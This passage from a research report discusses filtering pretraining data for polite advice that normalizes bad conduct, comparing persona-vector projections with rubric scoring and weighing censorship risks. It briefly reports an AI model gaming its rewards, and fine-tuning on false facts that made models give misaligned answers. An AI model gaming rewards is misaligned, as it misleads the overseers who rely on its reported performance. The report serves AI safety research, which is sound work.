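4. They average these results over all the answers that show the trait, do the same for the answers that don't, and subtract the second average from the first.

In symbols,

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{+} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{-}$$

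where $\bar{\mathbf{a}}_{+}$ is the average with the trait and $\bar{\mathbf{a}}_{-}$ the average without it. Adding a multiple of $\mathbf{v}$ to the activations while the model writes makes the trait stronger, which is some evidence that the direction really represents it.

To screen training data, researchers run each example through the model and measure how far its activations point along $\mathbf{v}$. The usual measure is the projection difference,

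$$\mathbf{v} \cdot \left(\mathbf{a}_{\text{training}} - \mathbf{a}_{\text{own}}\right)$$

where $\mathbf{a}_{\text{training}}$ comes from the answer in the training data and $\mathbf{a}_{\text{own}}$ from the answer that the model would have given by itself. Take a model with only two activations and $\mathbf{v}$ = (0.8, 0). If the training answer gives (0.7, 0.2) and the model's own answer gives (0.2, 0.3), the projections are 0.56 and 0.16, and the difference is 0.40. A large difference means that the example would teach the model to show more of the trait than it already does.

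*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) showed that this measure is an influence score simplified by ignoring the curvature of the error and some of the links between parameters and activations. It is also much faster to compute. For 1,000 examples, the projection difference took 142 seconds and a simpler version that leaves out the model's own answer took 57, while influence scores took 1,161 seconds, not counting the calculation of the curvature matrix.

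The team tested these methods by fine-tuning small models on mixtures of good and bad examples, then removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining. Projection did better than ordinary influence scores when the bad examples closely resembled the behaviour being tested, as with bad medical advice, but became unreliable when they resembled it less. On flawed mathematics problems, the simpler version sometimes failed completely to pick out the harmful examples. Advice on selling houses is probably closer to medical advice than to mathematics, but nobody has measured how well projection works on it.

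Kowal and colleagues also tried real data, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. A model trained on all of it had an "evil" score of about 2.3 out of 100, while a model trained only on the 5% with the lowest projections scored 0.8. Both scores are very low, but it is encouraging that the model trained on less data followed instructions just as well.

### What projection finds and what it misses

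According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, projection differences can flag examples that language-model filters miss. For example, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues took 12 facts that a model already knew and trained copies of the model to state a false version of each. The training text contained nothing harmful, yet it made some copies give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any of these datasets, and GPT-4o, asked to score harm, flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged at least 76% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. But the false facts projected higher than matched true ones on the persona vectors for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness.

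This doesn't show that projection is better than reading for meaning. The two filters screened for harm, and a model asked whether the statements were true might have caught them easily. A filter for bad advice would likewise test directly for the flaw it was meant to detect.

Projection also failed to predict the size of the effect. One set of false answers came from a model instructed to assert the falsehood, and the other described a world in which it was true. The two sets had similar projections, but the first misaligned the model more for 11 of the 12 facts. Like any rubric, persona vectors are also limited to measuring traits that someone has chosen in advance.

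Register may be a problem here too. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that the vectors for evil and impoliteness changed in parallel during training, which suggests that a model may represent the two in related ways. If so, a projection onto "evil" could be lower for passage A than for a rude version of the same advice. A vector for manipulativeness might avoid this, but the projection onto it might also be high for passage D, which is about manipulation. The paired tests would work on projections as well as rubric scores and would be a sensible first experiment.

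### What is untested at pretraining scale

The filtering experiments with persona vectors all used fine-tuning data, in which each example has a question and an answer. A web page has no question, so there is no obvious way to get the model's own answer for comparison. One could give the model the first paragraph of a column, let it write the rest, and compare its version with the columnist's, but that would be slow. *DataShield* (2026) avoids generating new answers by subtracting the projection of the prompt's last token from that of the training answer, and a page's title or opening might serve as the prompt. Nobody seems to have tried either method on web text.

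Computing time is another obstacle. At 57 seconds per thousand examples, even the simpler version would need about 370,000 hours on the same hardware to cover the 23.6 billion documents in *Essential-Web v1.0*, and many web pages are longer than the timed examples. Projection would therefore be practical only on a shortlist, after a faster classifier had ruled out most documents.

It is also unclear which model the vector should come from, since the model that will learn from the corpus doesn't exist yet. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that, in one open model, usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the finished assistant. A developer could perhaps train briefly, compute the vectors, and use them to screen the rest of the corpus. But the earliest vectors had a similarity of only about 0.3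 to the final ones, where 1 would mean the same direction. The study covered four traits, none a close match for normalized bad conduct, and did not establish which pretraining documents give rise to the vectors.

For some traits, it may not be possible to obtain a vector because the model refuses to write the examples. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports this for 6 of 106 combinations of trait and model, mostly for traits related to harm. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues obtained a vector for manipulativeness, so the problem is probably avoidable here.

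The rubric is also unproven, because nobody has measured how often two people would agree on its fields, or whether a small classifier could learn stance well enough to keep passage D while removing passage A. But anyone could check a rubric score by reading the page and disputing individual entries, which isn't possible with a projection of 0.40. So it seems better to flag pages by meaning and use projection to choose which flagged pages to review more closely.

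The three-version pretraining experiment could test both methods. Before training, the researchers would compute rubric scores and projections for the kept, removed and critical versions of the corpus. After training, they would check whether the scores or the projections had better predicted how the models advise and negotiate.

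## Whether lawful bad conduct should be scored

A developer can't leave this decision to the law, which forbids the lie in passage A but not the coldness in passage B. Scoring such text means calling some lawful advice bad, and people can reasonably ask what entitles an AI company to do that.

### The case for scoring

Nobody seems to have published an argument for scoring this kind of text in particular. The following one is a construction from the evidence in earlier sections:

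1. A model can pick up dispositions from text that approves of the conduct in question.
2. Polite text that recommends bad conduct gets through filters that catch crude text.
3. Models that give advice or sell things will meet the situations that such text is about.
4. So a model may come to recommend or practise this conduct, and developers have a reason to score the text that could teach it.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* provides the closest evidence on normalization for the premise about dispositions. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 machine-written documents about animal welfare. The documents presented welfare as a practical matter that competent institutions routinely consider, with better results for everyone, and never told anyone to care about animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassion towards animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on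 compassionate answers to questions. Appeals to trusted institutions worked especially well. In a separate comparison, documents about animals that never mentioned humans also made a model more compassionate towards humans.

Passage C is written in the same manner but expresses the opposite values. It presents tied visas as something a sensible firm takes into account. But the experiment's comparison was uneven, because the first model was trained on 27 times as many relevant tokens as the second. The documents also included the claim that AI assistants naturally develop empathy for animals. The effect was weaker without that claim, and a management article contains no claims about AI assistants.

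A document may not need to approve of bad conduct to influence a model. Researchers at Anthropic wrote one set of documents saying that its model Claude often games its rewards and another saying that it never does. The documents discussed this behaviour without demonstrating it. The researchers describe the effect they were studying as a model changing its behaviour because of facts about what models commonly do. If facts about people can work in the same way, a neutral article reporting that agents routinely invent offers might have some of the same effect as passage A, and a scorer that looked for approval would give it a zero.

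Nobody seems to have run a current filter over a set of columns like A to C, so the premise about filters rests mostly on the filters' written instructions and on tests of old classifiers. Filtering for quality is unlikely to help. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), a quality filter made a model worse at identifying toxic text and, surprisingly, more likely to produce it.

The premise about use is the safest. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper on AI and censorship, cites a six-country survey in which the share of people using generative AI every week rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025. Most of these users were looking for information. Some will have asked about a house sale, a difficult employee or a partner.

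Even if all three premises are true, they don't establish how large the effect is, and they support scoring the text rather than deleting it. The objections below concern both points.

### Whose norms the score would apply

Norms differ between cultures, trades and political views. Two experienced dealers may expect each other to lie about their limits, and Carr argued that business has its own ethics. A company that scored a corpus by one set of norms would carry them into every country where people use its model. Ball and Hackemann write that societies also define hate speech differently, and that any assessment will reflect the assessor's background.

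One reply, constructed for this report, is to score only clear wrongs and publish the rubric so that anyone can dispute an entry. Ball and Hackemann define misuse of AI in much the same way. They set aside borderline cases and count something as misuse only if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor contest the decision. *Alignment midtraining for animals* also calls for developers to disclose what they do to pretraining data, and for a range of parties to help choose the values.

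The clear class is less clear than it looks, because it includes advice to make someone suffer for refusing, unless something in the situation excuses it. A union handbook that recommends striking in the week before Christmas fits the first part of that description, and so does a guide to organising a boycott. Most people think some circumstances excuse a strike, but they disagree about which ones, largely along political lines. A labeller who flagged either passage C or the union handbook but not the other would be taking a side.

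A developer could avoid most of these disputes by scoring only deception about facts that matter to the target's decision. This would catch passage A but miss B and C. That seems acceptable for a first version, but a score designed to avoid political disagreement would cover only part of the subject.

The FineWeb-Edu filter already halves the share of business writing in a corpus, though nobody chose that as a policy on business ethics. This weakens the idea that a developer who refuses to score advice leaves the corpus as people wrote it, but it doesn't justify any particular rubric.

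### Knowing a trick and recommending it

Suppose a buyer pastes an agent's email into a chatbot and asks whether the rival offer it mentions sounds real. A model that had never read about agents inventing rival offers would be no use to her.

Experiments with toxic text suggest that the worry is justified. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, filtering out toxic text made a model less likely to write it but also worse at recognising it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the amount of clean web text fixed and added 4chan posts, up to 25% of the corpus. As that share rose, their billion-parameter models got steadily better at detecting toxicity but also wrote more toxic text. But when the researchers adjusted the models' internal activity to steer them away from toxicity, the models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan ended up less toxic than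 the one trained on none.

A score need not lead to removal, since a developer can instead label passage A, comment on it or replace it with something like passage D.

Replacement is the weakest of these options. Passage D describes the trick from outside, as agents "saying another offer has come in when none has", but an agent using it will tell the buyer that another party is very keen and that the agent would hate her to miss out. Reading people who use a euphemism in earnest presumably helps a model see through it, and a model trained on warnings might recognise a description of the trick more easily than the trick itself. Nobody has tested this. Practitioners may also write about a new tactic well before any critic does, so critical accounts would tend to be out of date.

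On the other hand, no realistic filter would remove everything. The two-pass scorer in the earlier example would miss 28% of the bad advice, and novels, court reports and forum complaints would still contain plenty of manipulation. A model would probably still learn the trick from the remaining text, but that text might also teach it the attitude.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests handling dangerous knowledge another way, by giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. The developer wouldn't need to train the complete model from scratch, since teaching the filtered model the missing material is fairly efficient. This arrangement makes sense for weapons research but little sense for sales tricks, because ordinary buyers are the people who most need to recognise an invented offer.

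### Whether post-training is cheaper

One objection to scoring is that developers already pay for post-training, and a few hundred examples of honest sales advice would cost far less than scoring billions of pages. Several results support this. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, the model trained on documents lost its lead after 5,000 ordinary training examples unrelated to animals (52.2% against 51.7%). If ordinary training can remove a value that was instilled deliberately, it can perhaps also remove one that a model picked up from scattered columns. Tice and colleagues also found that filtering brought only marginal gains once they had added documents about well-behaved AI, and that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models largely disappeared after post-training.

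The best evidence on the other side comes from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, which varied the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60%. More examples made the models better at resisting harmful requests, with most of the gain coming by 5%, but hardly changed their choices in moral dilemmas. Models trained on first-person comments throughout pretraining did better on those dilemmas at every share. The researchers conclude that post-training controls which character an assistant becomes but can't add values that the model didn't learn in pretraining.

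That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The safety examples were about harmful requests, so it isn't surprising that they did little for moral dilemmas. A developer who wanted a model to give estate agents honest advice would write examples of such advice, and the experiment didn't include anything so direct. When the team damaged its models with further training on chemistry, replaying 3,000 of the old safety examples restored most of what every model, including the ordinary one, had lost. Correcting a model afterwards seems to take little extra training, at least for models of this size.

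The main limitation of post-training is that developers have to know what needs correcting. They can write examples about invented offers once they have thought of them, but a corpus may contain hundreds of tricks that nobody on the team has come across. Scoring a sample of advice could give developers a list of these tricks to address in post-training, without removing any pages from the corpus.

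Mohri and Duchi (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, raise a more general doubt about whether filters are worth having. They found that large models trained for long enough tolerate low-quality text and even benefit from it. They allow that some data could be harmful, such as false content that looks identical to good content, but they didn't find much of it in Common Crawl. Passage A comes close to this description because it looks just like good sales advice, though it isn't false. Their results are a reason to filter less if the goal is to improve a model's abilities, but they don't show how such text affects its conduct.

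### Which writers would bear the mistakes

If a scorer flags six harmless pages for every bad one, it matters whose pages they are. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models, then rebuilt and tested the filtering methods they found. The filters reduced harmful content, but they also made groups that already face discrimination even rarer in the data.

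A filter for manipulation could easily do something similar to people who write about being manipulated. A migrant worker who explains on a forum how her employer used her visa as leverage against her will discuss the same things as passage C, in many of the same words. The same is true of a man who describes how his wife went cold until he agreed to move. This is an inference from other filters, but a developer could check it by counting how many first-person accounts a scorer flags.

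Fiction is hard to score when the scorer splits long documents into sections. A novel in which an old swindler teaches his apprentice to invent a rival bidder may well condemn the swindler overall, but the lesson, scored by itself, is indistinguishable from a sales column. Popular history has a milder version of this problem whenever a biographer admires a statesman's bluff.

Flagging Machiavelli's *The Prince*, by contrast, wouldn't be a mistake, because it advises rulers to break their word when keeping it would harm them, and to appear honest while doing so. Applied literally, the rubric would give it +1 for stance and perhaps 3 for harm, a higher score than passage A. Readers have argued for centuries about whether Machiavelli meant it, and Rousseau thought the book was a warning to the public. No labeller can settle that, and few people would want the book removed whatever the answer.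 A developer could exempt novels and old books by format and date and lose very little, since the concern is advice that passes for ordinary good sense today.

How much these errors matter depends on what the developer does with flagged pages. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports that, in tests on smaller models, commenting only on harmful documents worked less well than commenting on harmless ones too. A developer who used this method could therefore tolerate many false flags, because a thoughtful comment in an honest sales column does no damage. If the developer deleted flagged pages instead, every false flag would remove a harmless page from the corpus.

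### A tool that censors could use

Ball and Hackemann argue that researchers who try to make AI systems safe are also building tools for censors. They reason that alignment methods make a model follow somebody's intentions and values but do not ensure that those values are good. Governments and the companies that train large models can choose the values, so every improvement in the methods also gives them more control over what people can find out.

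They rate pretraining filters as the hardest method to misuse and the one with the deepest effect. A censor would need the whole training pipeline and enormous computing power, but a model can't state a fact it never read unless someone supplies it later. A word list is enough to remove mentions of a particular event, while a filter based on a language model could remove a viewpoint.

The paper won an award for position papers at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, credit it with "compelling, real-world evidence". For pretraining, that evidence includes a 2024 report in the *Financial Times* that Chinese AI companies filter out "problematic" information and compile lists of forbidden keywords. Ball and Hackemann also cite studies in which Western models gave censored answers to questions in Simplified Chinese,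 apparently because state control had shaped their Chinese training text. These are serious examples, but they involve keyword filtering and text from a censored web. The paper documents no case of anyone using a language-model filter to remove a viewpoint from pretraining data.

A scorer for normalized bad conduct would be a filter of that kind. Ball and Hackemann don't discuss advice columns, so this application of the argument is the report's own. The rubric's stance field finds texts that approve of something. Someone who replaced "inventing a rival offer" with "criticising the government" and named the state as the target could use the same pipeline to find dissent. The paired tests would also help a censor catch politely worded criticism.

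No published reply to the paper seems to have appeared, but Ball and Hackemann answer two opposing views themselves. The first is that alignment research should stop because adults don't need protection from material they have asked for. They reject this because badly aligned systems also hurt people. The second is that they exaggerate the danger, since governments can ban a model they dislike and democracies have laws and courts to prevent abuse. They reply that such protection depends on the rule of law and that many countries have no comparable legislation.

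The first half of that second view suggests the best defence of a scorer. A government that wants to sort web pages by viewpoint can already use any capable language model to do it, so a published rubric for sales tricks would save it only a few hours of work.

The worry about precedent is harder to dismiss. Once companies routinely remove lawful text because of its attitude, a government can ask them to add another category, and outsiders may never notice. Researchers may not warn about it either. Companies that produce language models fund much of the research, and Reboot's *ai alignment is censorship* argues that this encourages work on risks from models and users rather than on abuse of power by states or the companies themselves.

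Ball and Hackemann want developers to open their methods and data at least to independent auditors. They also want benchmarks that reveal what a model suppresses, and enough competition for users to go elsewhere. They don't propose giving up filters. In *The other side of AI safety* (2026), a news item from their university, LMU Munich, Ball says users should be able to understand what a system provides, withholds or refuses to answer. For a scorer, this would mean publishing the rubric, the error rates and the share of each topic removed. Publication wouldn't stop an authoritarian government, but it would make it harder to add quietly to the list of what is filtered in countries where people are free to complain.

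### Measuring, labelling and changing the corpus

The word "scoring" tends to lump together three decisions, and separating them eases much of the disagreement. This three-way division was devised for this report.

Measuring a corpus means finding out how much of this text it contains, and in which genres. This requires a random sample and a rubric that two people can apply with reasonable agreement. If 20 out of 2,000 advice pages recommended clear wrongs, the true share would probably be between about 0.6% and 1.5%, which is precise enough to decide whether the subject deserves more attention. Researchers can measure this without first showing that such text harms a model, and without removing any pages or giving a censor useful information. Where readers disagree about a page, the researchers can report the disagreement.

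**Labelling** means attaching a score to every document for other people to use. Errors affect particular pages and their authors. Readers might wrongly conclude from a public label that a named consultant recommends fraud, and other developers might use the labels as a deletion list without reading the accompanying warnings. The scorer should therefore have passed the paired tests, and its makers should know its precision separately for sales advice, first-person accounts, fiction and history. Authors also need a way to contest a label. Labelling requires more than reading a sample does, but it still doesn't require evidence about how the text affects a model.

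**Changing what the model reads** does require evidence from a pretraining experiment. Such changes include deleting or replacing text and adding critical comments or warning tags, which the model reads, unlike a score in a separate database. The experiment would need to show that the change improved a model's advice or its own conduct, that the improvement lasted through ordinary post-training, and that spending the same money on targeted post-training examples would have achieved less. The changed model should also be as good as the original at telling a buyer that an agent's email looks suspicious. Comments could go ahead on somewhat weaker evidence than deletion because they leave the original text in place, but no published experiment meets these conditions for either.
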